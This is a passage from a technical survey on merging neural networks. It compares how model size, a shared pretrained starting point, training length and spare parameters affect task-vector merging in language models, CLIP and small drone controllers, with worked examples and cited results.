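Larger language models have lower loss with or without merging. Merging nine experts reduced the loss by 0.077 at 0.5B and by 0.063 at 32B, which slightly narrowed the gap in loss between the two sizes. The percentage reduction was a little greater at 32B (12.8%) than at 0.5B (9.5%). Neither comparison suggests that size greatly changed the effect of merging.

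The second sense depends on the tail, which barely changes with size in most domains. For averaging, the fitted $\gamma$ is 0.137 for code, 0.027 for analysis (a branch of mathematics), and below 0.01 for the other seven domains. Growing the model 64-fold, from 0.5B to 32B, therefore cuts the tail by 43% for code and 11% for analysis. A separate fit that allowed negative exponents gave −0.006 for biology and chemistry, which would mean the tail grows very slightly.

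Putting the fitted values for algebra into the formula shows where the improvement comes from.

| Part of the algebra loss | 0.5B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.335 | 0.207 |
| Tail with one expert | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Tail with nine experts | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The models differ almost entirely in the floor. Wang and colleagues worked out how many experts a merge needs to get within 0.01 of it. For code, the number falls from eight at 0.5B to five at 32B. For biology, it is 18 at both sizes, twice as many as they had.

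The flat tail indicates that $\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ hardly fell with model size in eight of the nine domains. It should have fallen if task vectors became shorter with size or the losses became flatter along them, which are two reasons larger models might suffer less interference. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the second-order approximation and a fitted curve, and it concerns the average loss over all subsets. It still counts against the idea that large models have much more room for separate changes, at least from 0.5B upwards.

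### Comparing merged networks with their experts

A more direct test compares a merged network with the best expert for each skill, at two model sizes. Wang and colleagues published the scores needed for this as a check on their law. They used task arithmetic to merge five experts made from Llama 3.1 8B, and did the same with five made from Llama 3.2 3B. The "kept" columns below show the merged network's score divided by that of the best single expert on the same test.

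| Test | Best 3B expert | 3B merge | Kept | Best 8B expert | 8B merge | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.682 | 0.334 | 49% | 0.835 | 0.679 | 81% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.274 | 0.070 | 26% | 0.468 | 0.272 | 58% |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | 0.415 | 0.305 | 73% | 0.543 | 0.421 | 78% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.891 | 0.356 | 40% | 0.816 | 0.428 | 52% |
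| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.351 | 0.231 | 66% | 0.545 | 0.251 | 46% |

The larger model kept more of the experts' performance on four of the five tests, and much more in mathematics. This supports the PaLM-2 result better than the loss figures do, though it comes from only two models, which are from different Llama releases. Performance dropped a lot at both sizes, and interference is only one cause. Another is that Wang and colleagues scaled the task vectors down as they added more, so each expert's changes entered the merge at less than a fifth of full strength.

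Other comparisons of language models gave mixed results. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) reports that scores generally rose with size under every merging method it tested, on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. It attributes the rise to the larger models' capacity, which would help them without merging too. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) found similar behaviour in 3B and 8B Llama models and concluded that merging is "size agnostic". Its merged 3B model scored 0.826 at summarization, against 0.831 for a 3B model trained on all the languages together. The experts it merged did the same job in different languages, so they may have conflicted less than experts in mathematics and refusing requests.

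Very large models still lose performance when merged, and the choice of merging method still matters. In *SimMerge* (2026), merges of three experts from a 111-billion-weight base performed 12.4% to 14.5% worse than the expert for each task under three standard methods, including averaging and TIES. Using measures of how similar the experts were to choose a method for each merge cut the loss to 7.8%.

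How long the experts train complicates these comparisons. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports tests on 0.8B, 2B and 4B models with experts trained for different lengths of time. Under simple averaging, overtrained experts merged badly at every size, but the smallest model deteriorated fastest. The merged 0.8B model had lost nearly all its mathematical ability once its experts had trained for three times the reference duration. The 4B model declined more gradually, from 64.8% with briefly trained experts to 20.3% at five times that duration. TIES worked best with longer training, and the best duration increased with model size.

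A comparison at one training length can therefore overstate or understate the effect of size. Yadav and colleagues trained their experts for 2,000 steps by default at every size, adjusting the number for some tasks according to how quickly training converged. The same number of steps may overtrain a 1B model for merging but not a 64B model.

### Vision models

Merging also worked better at the larger size in CLIP, the pretrained image model. In the TIES paper, Yadav, Tam and colleagues used two versions of CLIP, whose image networks have about 88 million and 304 million weights, and merged eight image-classification experts made from each. The separate experts averaged 90.5% accuracy with the smaller version and 94.2% with the larger. Simple averaging reached 65.8% and 79.6%, or 73% and 85% of the experts' accuracy. TIES raised those shares to 81% and 91%.

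The larger version also divides images into smaller patches, so it receives finer detail, and it is a stronger model before fine-tuning, so size isn't the only difference between the two. Still, the improvement is large and appears under both methods, and these networks are much smaller than any of the PaLM-2 models.

The same paper contains a counterexample from text models, in which averaging seven experts kept about 80% of expert performance with T5-Base but only 67% with the larger T5-Large. TIES narrowed the difference, keeping 89% with T5-Base and 87% with T5-Large. Larger models often merge better, but the advantage can disappear with a different model family or merging method.

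### Whether the merging method stops mattering

Yadav and colleagues also concluded that the choice of method matters less at large scale. With eight experts from the instruction-tuned 64B base, all four methods scored 0.93. They suspect that experts this large are heavily overparameterized, which would leave less for the more elaborate methods to fix. But the gap between the best and worst methods did not shrink steadily with size. With eight experts from the instruction-tuned base, it was 0.03 at 1B and 8B, 0.15 at 24B, and zero at 64B.

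The Qwen2.5 results don't show the methods converging with size either. Adding experts narrowed the gaps between methods. At 32B, Wang and colleagues found that the methods' average losses were within about 2% of each other once the merge included eight experts. The gaps were just as small in the smallest model. With nine experts, TIES had 1.1% lower loss than averaging at 0.5B and 2.3% lower at 32B.

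Differences are much larger when the experts come from many different developers. In *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) examined whether merged networks would beat their own base models. They took four base models and, for each, twelve fine-tuned versions published by other people. They merged two to twelve versions at a time with six methods, drawing 15 random combinations for most merge sizes, and tested each merged network on 16 general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

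Task arithmetic was the only basic method that reliably gave a noticeable gain. Its merges of two versions beat the base about half the time, and its merges of six or more always did. With all twelve versions merged, the average gain was about one percentage point. Model Stock, which keeps the merged network very close to the base, gained only 0.13 points. Most of the other methods made the network worse. The exception was a variant of task arithmetic that strengthens the weaker directions of the merged change, and Hitit and colleagues attribute its success mostly to task arithmetic itself.

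The results for all twelve versions, in points above or below the base, show no consistent benefit from size:

| Base model | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.89 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.56 | −8.32 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.88 | −3.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.74 | −5.38 |

With task arithmetic, the larger Llama model gained more than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model gained slightly less than its smaller counterpart. With TIES, the larger model did worse in both families. Each figure comes from a single merge, but in the three models other than Llama 3.2 3B, the TIES losses generally grew as more versions were merged, so the large losses in those models are unlikely to be due to chance.

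Hitit and colleagues attribute their result to how far each method moves the weights from the base model. In their experiments, task arithmetic effectively averaged the task vectors and stayed near the base, whereas TIES moved the weights much further and damaged abilities the base already had. This agrees with the curvature estimate, in which harm grows with the square of the distance moved. Their result also depends partly on the settings, because a smaller $\lambda$ would have kept TIES closer to the base.

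Their test measures something different from the PaLM-2 study. Only about a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their base model on these benchmarks, so a merged network could succeed by recovering general ability that fine-tuning had damaged, without keeping any expert's special skill. The gains from task arithmetic are good evidence that merging public models can be useful, but weak evidence about interference between tasks.

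### What none of the studies varied

Each merge in these experiments combines experts from a single pretrained base. None of the experiments includes a pair of networks trained from different random weights, so they can't show whether size would help without a shared starting point. They also don't separate the effect of size from that of the base's quality. Yadav and colleagues changed the quality at a fixed size by instruction tuning, and this had a greater effect than a 64-fold increase in the number of weights. Nobody compared a small and a large base that were equally good at the tasks before fine-tuning.

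Even the smallest models in these studies are also far larger than small controllers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has about 90,000 times as many weights as the Crazyflie controller, and more than a hundred times as many as a controller with three million weights. The smaller CLIP image network is about 16,000 times the size of the Crazyflie controller. In addition, the experts all learned from fixed text or images, and none of these studies measured whether a merged network could keep a physical system stable.

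The fitted curves don't give sensible predictions when extended down to that size. For a language model with 5,572 weights, the algebra formula predicts a loss floor of about 19, which is higher than the loss of about 12 that a model would have if it gave equal probability to each of Qwen2.5's roughly 150,000 tokens.

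## What a shared pretrained starting point contributes

The simplest thing a shared pretrained base provides is a common order for the experts' hidden units. A controller small enough to work out by hand shows why that order matters.

### Two controllers with their units swapped

Suppose a controller receives one number, the error $x$, and should output a correction equal to $x$. Two hidden units are enough if each is a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Controller A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes

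$$f_A(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)=x .$$

Controller B has the same two units in the opposite order. Its input and output weights are both (−1, 1), and it also outputs $x$. But each of A's weights is the negative of B's weight in the same position, so averaging the two networks gives four zero weights and an output of 0 whatever the error. If we reorder B's units before averaging, B's weights become identical to A's, and the average network outputs $x$.

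The networks between A and B also perform poorly. A network a fraction $t$ of the way from A to B outputs $(1-2t)^2x$, so at $t = 1/4$ the correction is only a quarter of what it should be.

The loss barrier puts a number on this failure. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, define it for two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ as

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\sup_{t\in[0,1]}\Big[L\big(t\theta_A+(1-t)\theta_B\big)-tL(\theta_A)-(1-t)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

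Here $\sup$ means the highest value of the bracketed expression anywhere on the line. For the two controllers, let the loss be the average squared difference between the output and $x$, with the errors scaled so that $x^2$ averages 1. A and B both have zero loss, and the midpoint has a loss of 1, the same as a controller that always outputs zero. The barrier is therefore 1 before the reordering and zero after it.

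Experts fine-tuned from the same base model start with their units in the same order. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so units are unlikely to swap roles.

### How much training two networks must share

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how early two training runs can separate without creating a barrier. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training both on the same task, but with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then measured the classification error along the line between the copies' weights, and counted the pair as connected if the error stayed less than two percentage points above the copies' average.

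| Network | Images | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | None beyond the same initial weights |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% of the run |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

When the copies shared only their initial weights, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except LeNet, where it rose by less than one percentage point. Size doesn't explain the exception, because LeNet has 266,000 weights and ResNet-20 has 274,000. But LeNet's task is much easier, and its architecture and training settings also differ.

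Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after they separated. The barriers hardly changed, so the result depended on the state of the network when the copies separated.

A shared random seed may not be enough for small controllers, even though they are closer in size to LeNet than to a language model. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of small networks from the same initial weights and changed one factor at a time. With one hidden layer of ReLU units and plain gradient descent, the barrier on MNIST was 0.05 percentage points. Switching to Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, raised it to 2.86 points at a high learning rate. Starting with small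 steps and gradually enlarging them reduced it to 0.23 points.

Adam's effect was far worse in deeper networks. In four-layer networks without activation functions, the barrier was 47.74 points with Adam at the high learning rate and 0.06 with gradient descent. Harder images also raised the barriers. RL controllers commonly have two hidden layers and train with Adam, so developers can't assume that controllers trained from a shared seed will stay connected. A moderate learning rate may help, since it kept Adam's barrier to 0.07 points in the same four-layer networks.

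Starting from the same pretrained weights seems to prevent barriers between networks reliably, while sharing a seed does so only sometimes. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues from the same year, in which networks trained further from the same pretrained weights had no barrier between them, whereas networks trained from random weights clearly did.

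These results are about connecting networks that learned the same task. Merging experts is harder, and Mirzadeh and colleagues' own experiments come closer to it. They trained a network on one image task, then continued training it in two ways, on a second task alone and on both tasks together. With this shared start, loss stayed low along the straight lines from the network trained on both tasks to the first-task network and to the one that continued on the second task alone. But the loss on the first task rose along the line between those two single-task networks, which is the line that plain averaging uses.

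The connections also depended on what the tasks had in common. When Mirzadeh and colleagues removed shared structure, such as common low-level image features or consistent labels, they could no longer find a network that performed both tasks and was connected by a straight low-loss line to the network trained on the first task.

### Reordering the units after training

If two networks differ mainly in the order of their units, we can correct that after training. Entezari and colleagues (2022) conjectured that networks trained on the same task have few other differences that matter for averaging. As Tran and colleagues summarize the conjecture, the solutions found by gradient descent form an approximately convex set once we account for differences in unit order. In a convex set, the straight line between any two members stays inside the set, so the average of two good networks would also be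 good.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) introduced three ways to find the right order. For two controllers with two hidden layers each, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Leave controller A unchanged and compare every unit in its first hidden layer with every unit in B's. Activation matching does this by running the same observations through both networks and comparing how the units respond. Weight matching compares the units' weights and needs no data.
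2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve without trying all the possible orders.
3. Reorder B's units to fit the pairing. Each unit keeps its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weights.
4. Repeat for the second hidden layer. With weight matching, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the next, so the algorithm alternates between them until nothing changes.
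5. Average A with the reordered B.

If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the matrices that reorder the two hidden layers, B's weight matrices become

$$W_1'=P_1W_1,\qquad W_2'=P_2W_2P_1^\top,\qquad W_3'=W_3P_2^\top .$$

In the two-unit example, A's first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1. B's first unit has weights of −1 and −1, so its similarity to A's first unit, the sum of the products of corresponding weights, is −2. B's second unit has weights of 1 and 1, so its similarity to A's first unit is +2. Over both units, keeping B's order gives a total similarity of −4 and swapping gives +4, so the algorithm swaps B's units.

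The remaining method in *Git Re-Basin* uses gradients to search for an order of the hidden units that reduces the interpolated network's loss. That loss is what we care about, but the method needs training data. How well alignment works also varies with the network's width, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that Entezari's evidence came from wide, shallow networks.

Language models have further symmetries that reordering can't undo. In an attention layer, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others, we can multiply one weight matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting another. Tran and colleagues show that rotary position encoding, a common way to represent each token's position, removes some of this freedom but not all of it. Aligning two separately pretrained language models is therefore more complicated than aligning two small controllers with ordinary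 layers. Experts from a shared base usually need no alignment, despite these symmetries.

Alignment assumes that each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. This is plausible if both networks learned the same task from the same data, which is the case the conjecture covers, but less plausible if one learned to hover and the other to land.

Averaging two controllers can fail even when their units are perfectly matched. Suppose controller C should output the size of the error regardless of its direction. It can compute $|x|$ with the same input weights as A, (1, −1), and output weights (1, 1). Its units are already in A's order, and the average of A and C has output weights (1, 0). That average is correct for both tasks when $x$ is positive, but at $x=-2$ it outputs 0, while A should output −2 and C should output 2. Alignment can't remove this error because it comes from the difference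 between the tasks.

### Curved paths between independent networks

*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) connects independently trained networks without reordering their units, but by curved paths. The method moves one layer of the first network slightly towards the second, then rescales it because averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller. The average of two unrelated weight vectors of equal length, for example, is only 71% as long as either. The method then trains the network briefly to bring its loss back down, and repeats these steps until the layer has moved far enough to continue with the next one.

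The training loss never exceeded 0.006 along a path between two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. When Tian and colleagues ran an earlier method, AutoNEB, four times on the same kind of task, the loss peaked between 0.5 and 1.5. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) extended the approach to an image generator and a small model that matches pictures with captions.

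These paths show that good networks are not isolated from one another, but they don't make merging work. The midpoint of the straight line between two good networks can still be a bad network. Finding the curve requires further training on the original data, which merging is supposed to avoid. The two networks have also learned the same task, so a path between them doesn't combine skills.

Tian and colleagues point out that earlier studies sometimes described networks as independent when they had a common origin. In one well-known example, both networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained ResNet-50. Tian and colleagues do something similar in their own account of LeNet, where they cite Frankle and colleagues' result as evidence about independently trained networks, although Frankle's copies had the same initial weights.

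### Weight disentanglement

A common order of units explains why averaging two versions of the same skill can work. It doesn't explain why we can add task vectors for different skills. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, proposed a condition called weight disentanglement. Let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, and suppose that no input belongs to two tasks. A network $f$ is weight disentangled for a set of task vectors if

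$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\sum_t g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)+g_0(x),$$

where each $g_t$ is zero for inputs outside $D_t$, and $g_0$ is zero for inputs inside any of the tasks. The number $\alpha_t$ scales each task vector. In other words, adding the task vector for street signs changes what the network does with pictures of street signs and leaves its response to satellite photographs alone.

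Real networks only approximate this. For two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the error as

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}\Big[\operatorname{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t),\,f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu_t$ is the distribution of inputs for task $t$. For a classifier, the distance is 1 if the two networks give different answers and 0 if they agree. The formula therefore adds up how often the second task vector changes an answer on the first task, and the reverse. In CLIP, the error was small close to the base model and grew when the scaling numbers exceeded 1.

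Near-linearity is a simpler but incomplete explanation. If fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's output responds to them almost linearly, adding task vectors should add their effects on the output. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on the smallest of three CLIP models by replacing the network with its linear approximation and adding the same eight task vectors. Average accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the linear part of the response wasn't enough. When they fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, the merged network reached 76.5%, so linearity evidently helps. But even in a linear network, tasks could interfere badly if one task's change to the output were large on another task's inputs.

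The requirement that tasks have separate inputs suits image classification, where each task has its own kind of picture, but not the acrobatic and inspection policies for the Crazyflie. Both policies receive the same 17 numbers, and from the same tilted position the acrobatic one should recover quickly and the inspection one gently. No network with only those inputs can match both. Averaging such policies could at best produce a compromise, which may be what a developer wants, but weight disentanglement doesn't predict whether the averaged policy could fly the drone.

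*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) suggests how pretraining might produce disentanglement. It proves that disentanglement holds if the network uses distinct internal features for distinct tasks. The proof assumes that the network's output changes linearly with its weights, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP violates that assumption.

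### Task arithmetic from random weights

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether pretraining matters. They repeated the eight-task experiment with CLIP's image networks, which are vision transformers (ViTs), but started from random weights. The final column shows the original result with pretrained networks.

| Image network | Average expert from scratch | Merged from scratch | Untrained network | Merged from pretrained base |
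|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.5% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 71.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 40.6% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 75.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 18.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 85.1% |

Without pretraining, merging destroyed everything the experts had learned, even though they started from the same random weights and so each unit began in the same position in all of them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that networks become able to support task arithmetic during pretraining.

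The experiment also provides rare evidence about large networks trained from scratch, and size alone did not make merging work for them. ViT-L/14 has more than three times as many weights as ViT-B/32, but without pretraining, neither merged better than chance. With pretraining, the larger network merged much better.

The comparison is confounded because the experts trained from random weights were poor. The largest averaged only 18%, probably because these datasets are too small to train a big vision transformer from scratch. Training from random weights also changes the network far more than fine-tuning does. The merged networks may have failed because the weight changes were too large, because random networks are not disentangled, or for both reasons. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining matters here, but it doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

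### Longer training makes experts harder to merge

Even when experts share a pretrained base, how far they move from it affects how well they merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned experts for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged those trained for the same number of steps. They used eight image tasks for CLIP and seven language tasks for BERT and T5. The table compares the best merged accuracy with the accuracy after the longest training.

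| Base model | Weights | Task arithmetic, best | Task arithmetic, 2,048 steps | TIES, best | TIES, 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 72.7% (256 steps) | 69.8% | 75.8% (256 steps) | 73.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 85.6% (512 steps) | 84.0% | 87.7% (512 steps) | 86.2% |
| BERT Base | 110 million | 68.6% (128 steps) | 64.0% | 69.0% (32 steps) | 58.5% |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 73.7% (256 steps) | 70.1% | 75.7% (256 steps) | 72.2% |

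With longer training, the separate experts kept improving while the merged networks got worse. For ViT-B/32, the experts' average accuracy rose from 88.4% at 256 steps to 90.0% at 2,048. Plain averaging was the exception. Its accuracy changed little, but its best accuracy was well below that of task arithmetic and TIES for all four base models.

The larger CLIP model could be trained for twice as many steps before its merges declined, and they declined less afterwards. Larger versions of T5, with 770 million and 3 billion weights, also merged best at an intermediate training length. In the earlier tests on 0.8B to 4B language models, the smallest model deteriorated fastest. Long training still seems to cause damage in larger models, but later.

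Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorization. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training images accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so later training mostly fit unusual examples. The merged networks also got these examples wrong most often. Yet leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merges worse, so some of this late learning was useful.

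Their measurements of the task vectors suggest that the vectors' length matters more than sign conflict. They kept the largest 20% of each ViT-B/32 expert's changes and compared pairs of experts. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, sign conflict rose from 7.77% to 8.03% of the weights that at least one expert in the pair had kept. Their averages imply that about 46% of the weights that both experts had kept were in conflict at each point, so the small rise came from more overlap between the experts.

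The average squared size of the changes grew more than sixfold. (Horoi and colleagues call this measure variance, but their formula takes the differences from zero, not from their mean.) In the curvature estimate, harm grows with the square of the distance moved. A smaller $\lambda$ can shorten the combined move, but it also weakens what each expert learned. Horoi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ anew for every merge with a method that uses one.

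Long training can move the weights out of the region where the curvature estimate works. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this when they trained on each task for 20 passes through the data instead of 5. Along the path from the first task's network to the second's, the first task's loss was nearly flat at the start but much higher by the end.

When the base model is already capable, stopping fine-tuning early avoids much of the damage that longer training does to merging. Horoi and colleagues stopped each T5-Base expert soon after its accuracy on held-out data stopped improving, which took 269 steps on average. TIES merges of these experts reached 77.0%, almost five points more than merges of experts trained for 2,048 steps, although the two sets of experts differed by only 0.7 points on average. A controller trained from scratch can't be stopped this early, because it has to learn to fly before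 it is worth merging.

### What small controllers can share

Two small controllers can share a random seed, an early stretch of training, or a full period of pretraining, and each of these gives them more in common than the one before.

| Shared | What the controllers have in common | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same initial weights, so their units start in the same order | Reuse the seed |
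| Early training | The first things one policy learned, as well as its unit order | Train one policy briefly, copy it, and continue on separate tasks |
| Pretraining | A capable network that needs only small changes for each task | Train one policy on a broad range of tasks or recordings first |

Starting networks from the same seed takes no extra work and allows the subtraction that defines a task vector, but there is little evidence that it makes merging work. A shared seed was enough for LeNet on one easy task, but not for ResNet-20 on a harder one or for vision transformers on eight different tasks. In RL, each policy's actions also determine the data it trains on next, so two policies with the same seed may diverge faster than two image classifiers.

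Sharing early training is practical for most controllers. If the fractions for image classifiers carried over to the Crazyflie's 6 million time steps, the policies would need to share the first 90,000 to 1.2 million. No result shows that they do, and the fractions come from copies that continued on the same task. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) adds some evidence that the shared phase can be simple. A few hundred steps on a small part of the training data gave ResNets a starting point from which they could later have most of their weights removed and stay accurate. The better starting points also tended to have fewer barriers between copies. But these results concern removing weights from image classifiers, not merging policies.

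A small controller can be pretrained too. Eschmann and colleagues' 2,084-weight policy flies many different quadrotors, so it could serve as a base for experts that each specialize in one kind of flight. The experts would then have task vectors, as fine-tuned language models do, and those vectors might be short. Merging the experts might still fail, because Seo and colleagues' compact robot model had a shared pretrained base and planned much worse after merging.

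## What spare parameters contribute

According to the overparameterization hypothesis, large models merge well because each expert needs only a small part of the network, which leaves room for the other experts' changes. If that is right, small controllers should merge badly whatever their starting weights. Yadav and colleagues proposed a version of this hypothesis to explain why merging methods gave the same results at 64B parameters. They suggested, but did not test, that fine-tuning data is too limited to make use of all the weights in a very large expert. Seo and colleagues made the converse argument, attributing their robot model's poor merges to its limited number of weights.

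The indirect evidence comes from deleting fine-tuning changes. In the TIES paper, experts performed about as well without 80% of their changes, and DARE relies on similar redundancy. But deleting expert A's change to a weight returns it to its base value, which A may still depend on, while adding expert B's change would move the weight somewhere else. The deletions therefore show that many changes are unnecessary, but not that B can move those weights freely.

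### Why changes add in wide networks

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. In a wide network, training can produce a given change in the output by moving each weight very little. Take a hidden layer of $m$ units, and suppose the network adds up their outputs and divides by $\sqrt m$, a common scaling in the theory of wide networks. If each unit's output shifts by $1/\sqrt m$ in the useful direction, the total changes by

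$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\times m\times\frac{1}{\sqrt m}=1 .$$

Now add a second task vector of the same size. The output contains both separate effects plus an interaction, which comes from products of the two changes within each unit. Each product is about $1/m$, so the interaction is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\times m\times\frac{1}{m}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m} .$$

| Hidden units | Change per unit | Effect of one task vector | Interaction between two |
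|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) shows that, in the limit of infinite width, a network's output changes linearly with its weights. The effects of two task vectors then add.

This argument requires a shared starting point, because both sets of changes must apply to the same weights. It also requires the changes to stay small, which is plausible for fine-tuning but doubtful for a 64-unit controller trained from random weights to fly.

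### How much room extra dimensions provide

A larger network also has more directions in which its weights can move. The typical size of the cosine between two random vectors with $d$ entries is

$$|\cos(\tau_A,\tau_B)|\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt d} .$$

In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between a vector and $d$ mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average $1/d$.

| Number of weights | Typical cosine | Corresponding angle |
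|---|---|---|
| 5,572 (the Crazyflie controller) | 0.013 | 89.2° |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 89.8° |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 89.9994° |

Random changes are almost at right angles even in the Crazyflie controller, so a shortage of dimensions in this sense can't be what makes small networks hard to merge. The curvature estimate suggests a better measure of room, namely how much of B's task vector lies along the directions to which A's loss is sensitive. Suppose A's loss has curvature $h$ along $k$ directions and is flat along the rest. A random vector of length $\ell$ has on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length in the sensitive directions, which gives

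$$\text{harm to A}\approx\tfrac12\,h\,\ell^2\,\frac{k}{d} .$$

If 1,000 directions are sensitive, they make up 1% of the directions in a network of 100,000 weights and 0.00001% in one of ten billion. By this measure, size seems to help enormously.

The advantage depends on B's task vector being equally long in both networks. If fine-tuning instead moves each weight by a typical amount $s$, regardless of the network's size, then $\ell^2=s^2d$ and the harm is $\tfrac12hs^2k$, which does not depend on the number of weights $d$. Extra weights then reduce the harm only if each one moves less, or if the number of sensitive directions or the curvature falls. The nearly constant tail in the Qwen2.5 scaling law gave little sign of any of these.

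Task vectors are not random, either. The gradients that produce them depend on the features the base model already has, so the vectors may vary mostly within a small set of directions. If $v_i$ is the variance of the vectors along direction $i$, their effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

and the typical cosine becomes $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. If a ten-billion-weight model's task vectors vary equally along 10,000 directions and not at all along the others, their typical cosine is 0.01. That is larger than the figure for random vectors in the 100,000-weight network.

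In ACLArena, the cosines between separate training stages were within 0.004 of zero. If the largest was close to 0.004, it would be typical of random vectors with about 60,000 entries, and a language model has far more weights than that. The directions that two tasks share may also be the ones both are sensitive to, because both rely on the same features of the base model. Much more than $k/d$ of B's change would then be in directions that harm A.

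### Barriers at different widths

Training networks from scratch at several widths separates the effect of size from that of pretraining. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, using four kinds of image classifier on four image datasets. They trained the two networks in each pair from different random weights and measured the barrier between them without reordering any units.

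In networks with one or two hidden layers, the barrier rose with width, peaked at about the width needed to fit the training data, then fell to a small value. The fall began at smaller widths for handwritten digits and house numbers than for the more varied photographs in CIFAR. Widening a network that is only just large enough for its task can therefore make averaging worse before making it better. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, derived a related pattern for networks with one hidden layer that learn to copy another network. As width grows, the barrier left after reordering falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern called "double descent".

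Adding layers had the opposite effect to adding width. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers rose quickly as they added layers of 1,024 units to fully connected networks, although each extra layer added about a million weights. They also found high barriers in two deep architectures, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, at every width they tried. Altıntaş and colleagues found that depth also raised barriers between ReLU networks that shared their initial weights, even without Adam. So the total number of weights is a poor guide to whether two networks can be averaged.

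Ainsworth and colleagues introduced the alignment methods in *Git Re-Basin* and measured the barriers that remained after reordering the units. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at standard width, but widening the networks reduced it to zero. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took four times the standard width for VGG-16 and 32 times for ResNet-20. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wide ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the standard one. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, reordering removed only 67% of the barrier.

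Researchers offer different explanations for why reordering fails in narrow networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) also reports that enough width eliminates the barrier, and suggests that narrow networks really learn different solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues leave open the possibility that their algorithms missed a suitable order.

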